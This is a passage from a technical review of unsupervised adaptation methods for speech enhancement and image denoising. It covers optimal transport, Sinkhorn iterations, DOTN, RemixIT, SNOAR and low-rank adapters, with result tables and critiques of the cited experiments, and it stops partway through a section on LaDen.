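When the data are single numbers, pairing them by rank is always optimal under these costs. Fu and colleagues' histogram matching replaced each noise value with the Gaussian value of the same rank, so it is a simple case of optimal transport. Spectrograms and images can't be ranked this way, so a computer has to search for the optimal plan.

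Lu and Tsao's (2026) tutorial, *Optimal transport meets speech*, traces optimal transport to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 required all the mass at a point to go to a single destination. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed mass to be split among destinations, which guarantees that an optimal plan exists under mild conditions. Lu and Tsao emphasise that the Wasserstein distance remains informative when two distributions don't overlap. If all source values lie between 0 and 1, a domain classifier can separate them perfectly from target values between 5 and 6 or between 50 and 51. The Wasserstein distance is 5 in the first case and 50 in the second, so it still reflects a small improvement in alignment.

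### Entropy and the Sinkhorn iterations

With n examples on each side, the time for an exact solution grows roughly as n³, so doubling the data takes eight times as long. Most machine learning therefore uses an approximation that rewards plans for spreading out:

minimise ⟨γ, C⟩ − τH(γ), with H(γ) = −Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ

H is the entropy of the plan, and τ sets how much it counts. The solution always has the form γᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/τ). The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors u and v by rescaling rows and columns in turn:

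1. Compute K and set every vⱼ to 1.
2. Set uᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼvⱼ, so that each row adds up to the source weight aᵢ.
3. Set vⱼ = bⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼuᵢ, so that each column adds up to the target weight bⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both right.

In the two-point example with τ = 10, the first row step sends 0.458 of the total from 1 to 2, 0.042 from 1 to 6, and 0.25 from 4 to each target. Target 2 then receives 0.708 instead of 0.5. The column step corrects this but makes the row totals slightly wrong. After a few rounds, each correct pair has a share of 0.384 and each wrong pair 0.116, at a total cost of 5.28. With τ = 4, each wrong pair has a share of 0.024 and the total cost is 3.07. With τ = 1, the plan is almost the same as the exact optimal plan.

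The iterations consist of multiplications and divisions that a graphics processor can do in parallel. With a small τ, the exponentials can become too small for the computer to represent, so Lu and Tsao recommend working with logarithms. A large τ avoids this problem but matches each target example with many source examples.

### Matching inputs together with predicted outputs

Early transport methods for domain adaptation matched only the inputs. They moved each labelled source input to the weighted average of the target inputs matched to it, then trained on the moved inputs with the old labels. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, object that these methods assume the move preserves the relation between inputs and labels, which is not guaranteed. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, with source inputs between −1 and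 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2, pairing by rank moves every source input up by 2, which makes every label wrong. With noisy speech, a target frame of siren may resemble a source frame of a sung vowel, so the transport plan would supply the vowel as the clean reference.

Courty and colleagues therefore include the outputs in the cost. In the notation for noisy speech, let yᵢ be a noisy source recording, xᵢ its clean reference, ỹⱼ a noisy target recording and f the network. With squared distances, the joint cost is

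Cᵢⱼ = α‖yᵢ − ỹⱼ‖² + β‖xᵢ − f(ỹⱼ)‖²

The clean version of ỹⱼ is unknown, so the network's current estimate takes its place. Training alternates between two steps. With the network fixed, a solver finds the optimal plan. With the plan fixed, the network trains to bring its output for each target recording closer to the clean references of its partners. For squared error, this is the same as training on their weighted average

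x̂ⱼ = N_T Σᵢ γᵢⱼ xᵢ

where N_T is the number of target examples. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation* describes the speech version as using the clean recording of the most similar source example as a pseudo-label.

Suppose that source inputs 1 and 4 have the labels 5 and 0, and that the network currently outputs 1 for target input 2 and 4 for target input 6. With α = β = 1, pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 6 gives a transport cost of 2.5 for the inputs and 16 for the outputs, a total of 18.5. The swapped pairing matches inputs that are farther apart, but its total is lower, at 14.5 + 1 = 15.5, so the new training labels are 0 for input 2 and 5 for input 6. With β = 0.5, the totals are 10.5 and 15, so the first pairing is used and the labels are 5 and 0.

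Joint matching can therefore correct for misleading similarities between inputs if the network's predictions are already roughly right. If the predictions are wrong, it can reinforce the error, because training moves the outputs towards the labels that the plan assigns. It also fails on Zhao and colleagues' example when the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong labels, since these fit the plan perfectly.

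Courty and colleagues tested how the balance between inputs and outputs affects accuracy, using three classes of points that were rotated by 45° in the target domain. A very low weight on the inputs (α = 0.1) reduced accuracy. Weights of 50 and 100, at which the outputs have almost no influence, improved it. Values between 0.5 and 10 worked best. By default, Courty and colleagues divide the input distances by the largest one.

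This default worked well for estimating a device's position in a hallway from Wi-Fi signal strengths. In three transfers between devices, over 98% of the estimates were within six metres, at least ten percentage points more than with any competing method. In three transfers between time periods, joint matching was best only once. It also classified 78.7% of product reviews correctly, compared with 76.3% for domain-adversarial training and 75.9% without adaptation. None of these tasks required estimating a whole waveform or image.

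Courty and colleagues also prove a bound on the target error:

ε_T(f) ≤ W₁ + s + ε_S(f*) + ε_T(f*) + kBφ(κ)

The method minimises W₁, the Wasserstein distance between the labelled source data and the target inputs paired with their predicted outputs. The sampling term s shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_S + 1/√N_T, where N_S and N_T are the numbers of source and target examples. The function f* has the lowest combined error on both domains, so its two errors play the same role as the joint error λ in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem.

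The last term accounts for bad matches and would be large if sirens were paired with vowels. φ(κ) is an upper bound on the probability that the outputs of f* for two matched inputs differ by more than κ times the distance between the inputs. B is the largest difference between two outputs of f*, and k is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the output. The input weight in W₁ is α = kκ, so with a larger κ fewer matches count as bad, but W₁ increases.

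Only W₁ and s can be estimated without target labels, so a low transport cost does not guarantee a low error. The theorem also requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared error does not, because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

### Small batches and unequal content

A plan for 25,000 source and 25,000 target examples has 625 million entries. Deep networks therefore usually compute a separate plan for each random batch, which introduces a bias. In the two-point example, a batch with one source and one target value must match them with each other, so the average cost over all four possible batches is 8.5 instead of 2.5. Even the set {1, 4} compared with itself has an average batch cost of 4.5, although the true distance is zero.

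Using more batches makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its bias. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein (2019)* found the same problem when matching two collections of handwritten digits. Very small batches matched fewer images to the correct digit, and using more batches did not fix this.

Batches can also differ in content. If the target batch has a smaller proportion of speech than the source batch, the plan must match some target pauses with speech, so some errors are unavoidable, as with feature alignment. The plan must also match every outlier. If a loud click changes the target value 6 to 100, its pair alone adds 9,216 to the transport cost, and training will change the network a lot to reduce that cost.

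Unbalanced transport relaxes the requirement to use everything. It replaces the fixed row and column totals with penalties for departing from them:

⟨γ, C⟩ + ρ₁D(row totals, source weights) + ρ₂D(column totals, target weights)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of weights. With small ρ₁ and ρ₂, the plan can leave out examples that have no close match. Very large values restore ordinary transport. *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation (2021)* instead fixes the fraction that has to move. If that fraction is one half in the example with the click, the optimal plan moves 1 to 2 and leaves out the click.

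These remedies require choosing what fraction of the examples to match. If the fraction is too high, bad pairs remain, and if it is too low, unusual but useful examples are left out. *Optimal transport meets noisy label robust loss and MixUp regularization (2022)* reports that mispairings in batches can make adaptation harmful, and that unbalanced transport reduces them but doesn't eliminate them. It therefore adds a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

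### A critic for enhanced speech

Lin and colleagues applied joint matching to speech enhancement in their discriminator-constrained optimal transport network, DOTN. It needs the original training pairs and noisy target recordings, but no clean target references or noise labels. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of source pairs and a batch of noisy target recordings.
2. With the enhancer fixed, compute the joint cost and find the transport plan.
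3. With the plan fixed, update the enhancer to bring its target outputs closer to the matched clean references.
4. At set intervals, train the enhancer on the source pairs with ordinary squared error.
5. At set intervals, update the enhancer to raise the score that a second network, the critic, gives to its target outputs.
6. At set intervals, update the critic to give higher scores to clean source speech than to enhanced target speech.

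The input distance α‖yᵢ − ỹⱼ‖² does not depend on the enhancer's weights, so it affects step 3 only through the plan, which it helps determine in step 2. Step 4 guards against forgetting.

The critic h estimates the Wasserstein distance between clean source speech and enhanced target speech without computing a plan. It uses an equivalent formula:

W₁ = max over h of E[h(x)] − E[h(f(ỹ))]

The maximum is taken over all functions whose output changes no faster than their input. Lin and colleagues enforce this limit approximately by clipping the critic's weights to between −0.001 and 0.001. Unlike a domain classifier, the critic operates on the finished output rather than the hidden features, so those features can still contain information about the noise.

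The supplement, *Discriminator-Constrained Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Noise Adaptive Speech Enhancement (Lin, Tseng and colleagues, 2021)*, explains that transport alone was not enough because training only on squared error tended to erase parts of the speech. This is plausible because x̂ⱼ can be an average of clean spectra from different sentences, which loses detail.

The update intervals needed some tuning. In one experiment, the critic was updated at every transport step, and the enhancer was updated with the critic's guidance at every second step. In the other, the intervals were 5 and 10 steps. Lin and colleagues say that training usually succeeds when transport steps are the most frequent, followed by critic updates and then critic-guided enhancer updates. A user without clean target speech would have difficulty telling which intervals suit a new noise.

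### Results by noise and SNR

In the first experiment, the source domain was 11,572 VoiceBank sentences with noise from buses, cars and the metro. The target domain was 824 sentences from two other speakers, with noise from traffic, a café or a public square. In the second, the source domain was sentences from the TIMIT speech collection with five stationary noises, and the target domain was 192 other sentences with noise from a helicopter, a crowd at a party, a cafeteria or a crying baby. Target SNRs ranged from −9 to 9 dB in both experiments, and the source data covered the same range or a wider one, so the domains differed in noise type and speakers.

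Lin and colleagues compared DOTN with domain-adversarial training and with a multi-source version that has a separate domain classifier for each source noise. They had to adapt the multi-source method, which was designed for classification. The table gives averages over the seven target SNRs.

| Target noise | PESQ: adversarial | Multi-source | DOTN | STOI: adversarial | Multi-source | DOTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
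| Traffic | 2.094 | 2.315 | 2.525 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Café | 1.679 | 2.136 | 2.244 | 72.4% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Public square | 2.266 | 2.477 | 2.577 | 79.8% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Helicopter | 1.400 | 1.903 | 2.083 | 56.9% | 72.2% | 75.7% |
| Crowd | 1.711 | 1.766 | 1.780 | 65.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Cafeteria | 1.545 | 1.825 | 1.843 | 59.4% | 68.0% | 67.9% |
| Crying baby | 1.635 | 1.708 | 1.647 | 70.3% | 74.3% | 76.9% |

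DOTN has the highest average PESQ for six of the seven noises, but its lead is very small in crowd and cafeteria noise. The PESQ scores at individual SNRs show where it fails.

| SNR | Traffic: adversarial | Multi-source | DOTN | Crowd: adversarial | Multi-source | DOTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 dB | 1.307 | 1.670 | 1.863 | 1.483 | 1.150 | 1.056 |
| −3 dB | 1.718 | 2.153 | 2.395 | 1.528 | 1.560 | 1.559 |
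| 3 dB | 2.381 | 2.535 | 2.740 | 1.736 | 1.986 | 2.042 |
| 9 dB | 3.016 | 2.854 | 3.015 | 2.200 | 2.355 | 2.447 |

In crowd noise at −9 dB, DOTN also has a lower STOI than adversarial training (45.1% against 54.4%). Lin and colleagues attribute such results to background speech, which can drown out the target speaker. At −9 dB the crowd has about eight times the speaker's power, and a critic that scores anything resembling clean speech highly does little to train the enhancer to remove the louder voices.

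A listening test was more favourable to DOTN. Thirty-one people rated recordings at −9 to −3 dB on a scale from 1 to 5. In traffic noise, DOTN averaged 4.01, against 2.62 for adversarial training. Even in crowd noise at −9 dB, DOTN averaged 2.13 and adversarial training 1.84, the reverse of their PESQ order. The test used only two recordings per method and condition, and listeners may have given good ratings to clear speech from the wrong person.

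The main results contain no scores for unprocessed recordings or for the same enhancer without adaptation, so they don't measure how much DOTN gained from adapting. The supplement compares DOTN with a Transformer trained on the same source data without adaptation. The Transformer's PESQ was 2.496 in traffic, 2.225 in the café and 2.610 in the public square. DOTN's PESQ was 0.029 higher in traffic, 0.019 higher in the café and 0.033 lower in the public square. DOTN's STOI was about one point higher in all three.

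DOTN uses a recurrent network rather than a Transformer, so adaptation may have contributed more than these small differences suggest. But the unadapted Transformer also outscored both adversarial methods by a wide margin, so DOTN's lead over them is weak evidence that optimal transport is a strong remedy for mismatch.

The noisy target recordings were also part of the training data, and the paper describes no separate target recordings for testing. The scores therefore measure how well the method cleans up a fixed collection of recordings after training on it. They don't establish how well the adapted network would handle a new recording from the same street.

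Lin and colleagues did use new recordings in one small test, where they ran networks adapted to traffic noise on real speech from cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. The average DNSMOS rating was 2.73 for the noisy speech, 3.12 after adversarial training, 2.99 with the multi-source method and 3.27 with DOTN. The samples came from only two speakers, and the test again lacked an unadapted enhancer for comparison.

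Lin and colleagues also adapted DOTN to several noises in turn. Its scores on helicopter noise stayed about the same after adaptation to one or two other noises and fell moderately after a third. This suggests limited forgetting of earlier targets, but the experiment did not measure performance on the original source noises. In the VoiceBank experiment, DOTN took about 15 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 3 for adversarial training and 30 for the multi-source method.

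### Image denoising without pairs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Denoising Learning*, do without source pairs altogether. They train on noisy images and on clean images of other scenes, or of the same scenes in no particular order. The network f has to

minimise E‖y − f(y)‖, with f(y) distributed like clean images

The transport cost keeps the denoiser's output close to the noisy input, which helps rule out wrong solutions that still match the clean distribution. Suppose the single-gain denoiser receives a Gaussian signal with Gaussian noise, each with a variance of 1. Its output has the same distribution as the clean signal if the gain is either 0.707 or −0.707. The negative gain would turn bright areas dark, and only the transport cost rules it out, because that gain moves the values much further from the input.

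A gain of 0.707 gives a mean squared error of 0.586, which is 0.7 dB worse than the 0.50 from the best gain of 0.5. The estimate with the lowest error varies less than the clean signal, which appears as blur in images. Matching the distribution restores the missing variation but increases the average error.

In practice, Wang, Wen and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty, which a critic estimates:

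E‖y − f(y)‖ + λW₁(outputs, clean images)

They prove that any λ above 1 gives the same solutions as the strict condition. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the path from the noisy distribution to the clean images through the outputs can't be shorter than the direct path. At λ = 1, every stopping point on the direct path gives the same total distance, including leaving the noisy images unchanged. Above 1, the remaining distance counts more than the distance covered, so the weighted total is smallest when the outputs match the clean distribution.

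On Gaussian noise with σ = 15, the trained networks reached a PSNR of 33.99 dB at λ = 1/30, compared with 31.44 dB at λ = 1 and 30.97 dB at λ = 1/100. This contradicts the theory, which predicts that any λ below 1 leaves the noise in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues explain that the critic only approximates the Wasserstein distance, so they tune λ for each task. Choosing λ by PSNR requires clean references, which users of this method lack.

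The table compares their method with the same network trained on pairs and with a version that uses only the critic.

| PSNR | Untreated | Trained on pairs | Critic only | Critic and transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 15 | 24.69 dB | 34.92 dB | 29.97 dB | 33.99 dB |
| Gaussian, σ = 50 | 14.15 dB | 29.43 dB | 25.93 dB | 28.11 dB |
| Poisson | 18.65 dB | 31.63 dB | 29.47 dB | 30.59 dB |
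| Spatially correlated | 25.53 dB | 31.86 dB | 30.52 dB | 32.08 dB |
| Real microscope images | 28.17 dB | 35.28 dB | 31.79 dB | 35.73 dB |

Adding the transport cost to the critic improves results by 1 to 4 dB. Even with the critic alone, the network removes much of the noise instead of producing unrelated clean pictures. *Generative Modeling with Optimal Transport Maps (2021)* offers an explanation: convolutional networks tend to learn mappings with a low transport cost even when no term in the loss encourages it.

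For Gaussian and Poisson noise, training without pairs gave a PSNR about 1 dB lower than training on pairs, roughly the loss expected from the single-gain example. For correlated noise and microscope images, training without pairs did slightly better. The transport criterion can't explain this improvement, because it isn't designed to maximize PSNR. The network trained on pairs probably didn't reach its own optimum.

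Performance also depends on the choice of clean images. In the microscope test, the clean set consisted of averages of 50 exposures from the same collection. When the clean images came from another microscope collection, the PSNR fell from 35.73 to 34.49 dB. This is the problem of unequal content in image form, since the network has to make its outputs resemble the images in the clean set.

A follow-up, *Optimal Transport Based Unsupervised Restoration Learning Exploiting Degradation Sparsity* (2023), also assumes that the degradation has a sparse representation, meaning that a few non-zero numbers can describe it.

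### Speech enhancement without pairs

Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *UnSE*, applied the same criterion to speech. Their enhancer is trained to keep its output close to the noisy spectrogram, while a critic compares that output with unpaired clean speech. The closeness term has a weight of 10, which corresponds to λ = 1/10, again below the range that the theorem covers.

On VoiceBank-DEMAND, Jiang and colleagues' method raised PESQ from 1.97 to 2.45. DOTN, which they retrained with its published code, reached 2.28. Their method's extended STOI score rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, and DOTN had a slightly higher DNSMOS rating (2.97 against 2.92). They call their results competitive with training on pairs, but they compared their method with only four older supervised enhancers, whose PESQ scores ranged from 2.17 to 2.39. In the UNA-GAN experiments on the same collection, an enhancer fine-tuned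 on target pairs reached a PESQ of 2.95.

They also tested whether the enhancer helps the small English version of Whisper transcribe speech from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. The table gives the WER for simulated mixtures and real recordings.

| Enhancer | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.25% | 10.68% |
| Trained on simulated pairs | 12.30% | 29.64% |
| Transport, same simulated data without pairing | 8.88% | 15.45% |
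| Transport, real noisy recordings | 8.31% | 12.87% |
| The same, trained further on the real test recordings | 8.25% | 11.98% |

Optimal transport harmed speech recognition on real recordings far less than training on simulated pairs did, and adapting to the test recordings reduced the harm further. Whisper still did best on these recordings with no enhancer. The term that keeps the output close to the noisy input may partly explain why transport did less harm, since blending noisy and enhanced speech also helped recognisers in Li and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to the weights in its loss.

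### Other costs for speech

Squared distance between spectrograms is a questionable measure for matching noisy speech. Recordings of the same sentence in a café and in a helicopter can be far apart, and recordings of two different sentences in similar noise can be close. One of the enhancers in Lu and Tsao's tutorial instead compares enhanced and clean speech using the features of wav2vec, a network trained on large amounts of speech. Its loss adds the Wasserstein distance between these features to the usual waveform error. The features are meant to represent speech sounds, so a change that turns one sound into another should raise the loss more than a harmless change in volume. The enhancer still needs clean references, because it trains on pairs of clean and noisy speech.

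DOTN remains the tutorial's main example of adapting speech enhancement to new noise. Most of the other speech methods the tutorial covers are classifiers, such as those that recognise languages, speakers or emotions, or detect synthetic speech. Their task is easier than enhancement because a matched source example only has to supply the right class, not the right waveform.

Lu and Tsao also describe speech recognisers that use transport during training to match audio frames with the words of a transcript. Ordinary transport ignores the order of the frames, so these systems penalise matches between a frame and a word at very different positions in the sentence. Unbalanced transport also lets them leave noisy frames unmatched while still matching every word. Neither technique applies directly to DOTN, because it matches recordings of different sentences and has no transcript to identify the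 frames that contain speech.

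## Training on the model's own clean estimates

Whereas joint matching trains an enhancer on clean speech from other sentences, self-training uses the enhancer's own output as the missing clean reference. This pseudo-clean target may contain leftover noise or lack parts of the speech. Self-training methods alter the input, the target or both, because a network would learn nothing from being trained to reproduce its existing output from the same noisy recording.

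### RemixIT

Tzinis, Adi and colleagues (2022), in *RemixIT*, alter the input by exchanging the noise between recordings:

1. Take a batch of noisy target recordings.
2. Let a teacher, an enhancer trained on other data, split each recording yᵢ into a speech estimate x̂ᵢ and a noise estimate n̂ᵢ that add up to yᵢ.
3. Shuffle the noise estimates, so that each speech estimate gets the noise of another recording: x̂ᵢ + n̂ⱼ.
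4. Train a second network, the student, to recover x̂ᵢ and n̂ⱼ from this mixture.
5. Update the teacher from the student at intervals.

If one sentence in the batch has a running tap in the background and another has a barking dog, the student has to recover the first sentence from a mixture with the barking. The method needs no clean target speech, no separate noise recordings and, once the teacher exists, no source data.

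With plenty of recordings, Tzinis and colleagues replace the teacher with the student every 20 passes and start a new, deeper student. With few recordings, the student starts from the teacher's weights, and the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's after each pass. When they froze the teacher, the student stopped improving earlier.

The gains are smaller when the first teacher is better. On the test set of the Deep Noise Suppression (DNS) Challenge, a teacher trained without any clean speech had an SI-SDR of 14.8 dB. A student of the same depth reached 15.5 dB and a deeper one 16.0 dB. A better teacher, trained on clean and noisy pairs from another collection, reached 17.6 dB. A student of the same depth also reached 17.6 dB, but its PESQ was 2.52, down from the teacher's 2.61. Only a deeper student improved on the teacher's SI-SDR, reaching 18.0 dB, and the added depth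 may account for all of that gain. The same deep network trained on clean and noisy pairs from DNS reached 19.7 dB.

With only 150 to 3,000 target recordings, the gain was at most 0.8 dB and tended to be larger with more recordings. Further training did not improve the teacher's estimates where they were extremely poor, with an SI-SDR between −30 and −10 dB.

### Errors that fade and errors that remain

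Let x be the clean speech and f the student's output. The squared difference between the output and the pseudo-clean target x̂ is then

E‖f − x̂‖² = E‖f − x‖² + E‖x̂ − x‖² − 2E⟨f − x, x̂ − x⟩

E‖f − x‖² is the loss for training on true clean speech. E‖x̂ − x‖² is the teacher's error, which doesn't depend on the student. The last term measures how closely the two networks' errors align. If that term were zero, x̂ would be as good a training target as x.

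Tzinis and colleagues argue that remixing pushes this term towards zero, because the student has to recover the same estimate when it is mixed with many different noises. Their proof for an unlimited number of remixes treats the student's average error as a constant, but that error depends on the weights being trained. A student that reproduced x̂ perfectly would have zero loss but would still make all of the teacher's errors. Remixing can therefore remove only the errors that the student can't predict from the remixed recording.

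Leftover noise is an error of this kind. Cornell and Maciejewski (2026), in *SNOAR*, suppose that the teacher leaves a fraction λ of the noise in its speech estimate and puts the rest in its noise estimate. The student then receives

x + λnᵢ + (1 − λ)nⱼ

and has to return x + λnᵢ. If both noises are of the same kind and equally strong, the student can't tell them apart. The best it can do is to pass on a fixed fraction of their sum:

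λ′ = λ² / (λ² + (1 − λ)²)

This is the formula for the best single gain, with the leaked noise in place of the signal. A teacher that leaks 40% of the noise amplitude produces a student that leaks 31%, and the next two generations leak 16% and 4%. If the teacher leaks 60%, the leak grows to 69%, 84% and 96%, and keeps growing until the network returns its input unchanged. The first teacher therefore has to cut the noise by more than 6 dB, to less than half its amplitude.

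The calculation assumes that the student can separate speech from noise, which the single-gain denoiser can't do because it scales both equally. With a noise variance of 1, one round of remixing raises its gain from 0.8 to 0.94, further from the best value of 0.5, and its true error rises from 0.68 to 0.89.

Missing speech is more persistent. If the teacher always removes faint "s" sounds, they are absent from every speech target, so the student isn't trained to restore them. Because the speech and noise estimates add up to the recording, the missing sounds end up in the noise estimates, and the student learns to remove them as noise.

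Cornell and Maciejewski correct the teacher's estimate before remixing. They subtract a scaled copy of the noise estimate to remove leaked noise, then blend in 20% of the original recording to restore lost speech. Li and colleagues used a similar blend to improve speech recognition. The table gives results for a teacher trained without clean speech, on speech mixed with WHAM! noise, which was recorded in places such as cafés and bars.

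| Network | SI-SDR | PESQ | WER | Speech kept | Noise leaked | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8.32 dB | 1.54 | 15.3% | 0.912 | 0.218 | 0.085 |
| RemixIT student | 12.10 dB | 1.61 | 13.3% | 0.939 | 0.026 | 0.062 |
| SNOAR student | 13.25 dB | 2.02 | 10.9% | 0.949 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| Trained on clean pairs | 13.68 dB | 2.26 | 9.5% | – | – | – |

Both students remove nearly all of the leaked noise, as the formula predicts. SNOAR's advantage comes from keeping more speech and adding less distortion. The blend is only safe after the subtraction. Without it, the student left most of the noise in its output, and SI-SDR fell to 0.23 dB.

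RemixIT's scores in the table also depend on when training stops, because they peaked early and then declined. On real recordings, RemixIT lowered the predicted listener ratings for all three teachers that Cornell and Maciejewski tried. With the weakest teacher, it reduced WER from 22.1% to 20.3%, but with the strongest, it raised WER from 17.1% to 18.4%. SNOAR reached WERs of 18.4% and 15.4% with the same two teachers, respectively.

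### Rank-1 adapters in 111 scenes

RemixIT retrains a whole network, which is a lot of work for a hearing aid. Cheng and Liu freeze the network and train low-rank adapters instead. An adapter adds a small correction to a weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + βBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so correcting a 128 × 128 matrix takes 256 new numbers instead of 16,384. The factor β scales the correction.

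One of the two networks is a GRU, a recurrent network with 230,144 weights. Adapters on its input and output layers have 512 trainable parameters, or 0.22% of the network's size. The other network, a DPRNN, has 89,258 weights but takes about 90 times as much computation. Its adapters have 708 trainable parameters.

Adaptation in a new scene works as follows:

1. The original network, without adapters, estimates the speech in a noisy clip.
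2. Software adds a noise clip from the same scene to this estimate, at a random SNR between −5 and 5 dB.
3. The network with adapters processes the mixture, and the adapters change to bring its output closer to the estimate.

The teacher is always the original network, so errors can't build up from one teacher to the next. The adapted network can still outperform the teacher. The added noise is usually much stronger than the noise left in the teacher's estimate, so the adapters mainly learn to remove the kind of noise that was added.

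Each scene allows 20 updates of 24 two-second clips, for a total of 480 clips, or 16 minutes of audio if none repeats. The paper gives half these totals because of an arithmetic error.

Cheng and Liu tested the method on isolated scenes, starting each adaptation from the original network, and on a sequence of scenes, where each adaptation continued from the previous scene's weights. The table gives the GRU's results.

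| Version | STOI, −8 to 0 dB | 0 to 5 dB | 5 to 10 dB | SI-SDR, −8 to 0 dB | 0 to 5 dB | 5 to 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 71.01% | 84.85% | 90.99% | 3.86 dB | 6.82 dB | 9.58 dB |
| RemixIT, isolated | 71.64% | 84.96% | 91.07% | 4.64 dB | 8.27 dB | 11.50 dB |
| Adapters, isolated | 71.96% | 85.34% | 91.38% | 4.71 dB | 8.36 dB | 11.43 dB |
| RemixIT, sequence | 70.34% | 83.13% | 88.63% | 4.63 dB | 8.42 dB | 11.03 dB |
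| Adapters, sequence | 72.65% | 85.84% | 91.64% | 4.84 dB | 8.65 dB | 11.89 dB |

The paper's headline figure is an average SI-SDR gain of 1.51 dB from 20 updates per scene. This is the average for both networks across the sequence of scenes, and by the middle of the sequence a network has had over 1,000 updates. In isolated scenes, where a network gets only 20 updates in total, the average gain is 1.07 dB. RemixIT gains 1.22 dB in isolated scenes because it does better with the DPRNN.

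The adapters' higher gain in the sequence suggests that much of what they learn carries over between scenes. All 111 scenes combine speech from one collection with noise from another, and neither collection was in the original training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adapting to these two collections rather than to a particular café.

Cheng and Liu also compared adapter sizes. A rank-1 adapter with β = 64 averaged 8.17 dB SI-SDR, slightly better than the 8.03 dB of a rank-64 adapter with β = 1, which has 64 times as many trainable parameters. But the larger β also makes each update change the weights more, which matters when there are only 20 updates, so the comparison doesn't show that rank 1 is enough in general.

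### Drift over a sequence of scenes

In the sequence, RemixIT lowered the GRU's STOI below that of the unadapted network at all three noise levels, although its SI-SDR stayed well above the unadapted network's. In the mildest noise, its STOI was 88.63%, lower than the 89.25% of the untreated recordings, so by this measure the processing made speech harder to understand. With the DPRNN, RemixIT's STOI was slightly below the unadapted network's in isolated scenes too, so moving between scenes does not explain all of the loss.

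Cheng and Liu blame the accumulated drift of the weights. The adapters limit this drift because they can change the network only in a few directions. Removing the adapters also restores the original network exactly, which is a simple safeguard against forgetting. The experiment doesn't test how well the adapted network still handles earlier scenes.

Resetting the network avoids drift but discards anything learned in one scene that would help in the next. *Test-time adaptation for speech enhancement with an autoregressive speech prior* resets the weights after each recording, because continued training would eventually make the output independent of the input. Speech recognisers have the same problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists AWMC, which prevents this collapse during continual adaptation, and DSUTA, which combines a fast-changing model with a slow-changing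 one.

### Where the noise clips come from

Cheng and Liu took their noise clips from noise-only recordings made at the same place and on the same day as the test noise. To get such clips, a device in a restaurant would have to find pauses in the conversation. Cornell and Maciejewski suggest labelling these pauses by hand or using a voice activity detector, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech.

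The amount of noise a device could collect depends on the conversation. In *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*, Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024) estimated that 22% of the audio from a set of real dinner parties contained only noise. At that rate, 16 minutes of conversation would provide about three and a half minutes of noise, though many of the pauses would be shorter than two seconds. The researchers used written transcripts to help find the pauses, which a device couldn't do because it has no transcripts.

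A detection error could put the voice of the person across the table into a noise clip, and the adapters would then learn to remove that voice. Babble makes detection errors more likely, since a detector may also classify the background voices as speech and find no pauses.

The device could instead use the teacher's noise estimates, as RemixIT does. This may reduce performance only slightly. When Tzinis and colleagues raised the share of remixes with real noise clips from 1% to 50%, SI-SDR improved by only 0.3 dB on one test set and 0.4 dB on another.

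### Adding labelled source data

A student model learns little from a poor teacher. Frenkel, Goldberger and Chazan (2023) examined such a case in *Domain Adaptation for Speech Enhancement in a Large Domain Gap*. Their source domain was English speech with café and bar noise, and their target domain was speech in six other languages with a wide range of noises. They first used domain-adversarial training to make the features of the two domains more alike, then ran RemixIT with labelled source examples mixed into the training.

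A domain classifier picks the 30% of source examples that most resemble the target. This percentage shrinks by three points with each pass. The table gives the results at 0 dB.

| Training | PESQ | STOI | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1.443 | 77.7% | 8.23 dB |
| RemixIT | 1.496 | 79.0% | 9.92 dB |
| Domain-adversarial | 1.859 | 83.4% | 12.86 dB |
| Domain-adversarial, then RemixIT | 1.750 | 82.9% | 12.72 dB |
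| The same, with similar source examples | 1.861 | 83.7% | 13.26 dB |
| Target pairs | 1.900 | 84.2% | 13.17 dB |

Adversarial training produced most of the improvement. Adding plain RemixIT made all three scores slightly worse at this SNR, and adding source examples reversed the decline. Randomly chosen source examples reached 13.01 dB, almost as good as similar ones. In practice, the source data acts more like replay than the monitor of target quality that Frenkel and colleagues describe, because nothing in the method detects or rejects a bad pseudo-clean target.

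They also conclude that changing the language has a major effect. The source-trained network was 1.5 dB behind a target-trained one on English test speech and 4.9 dB behind on the other languages. However, the English recordings had an average SNR of 9 dB and the others about 0 dB, so the heavier noise may explain much of the difference.

### Clean targets in an embedding space

LaDen, the method of *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement via Domain Invariant Embedding Transformation*, estimates only a summary of the clean speech. WavLM, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech, converts a recording into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers averaged over the whole recording. Let x′ be the embedding of the clean speech and y′ that of the noisy speech. LaDen assumes that a single matrix A connects them:

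x′ ≈ Ay′

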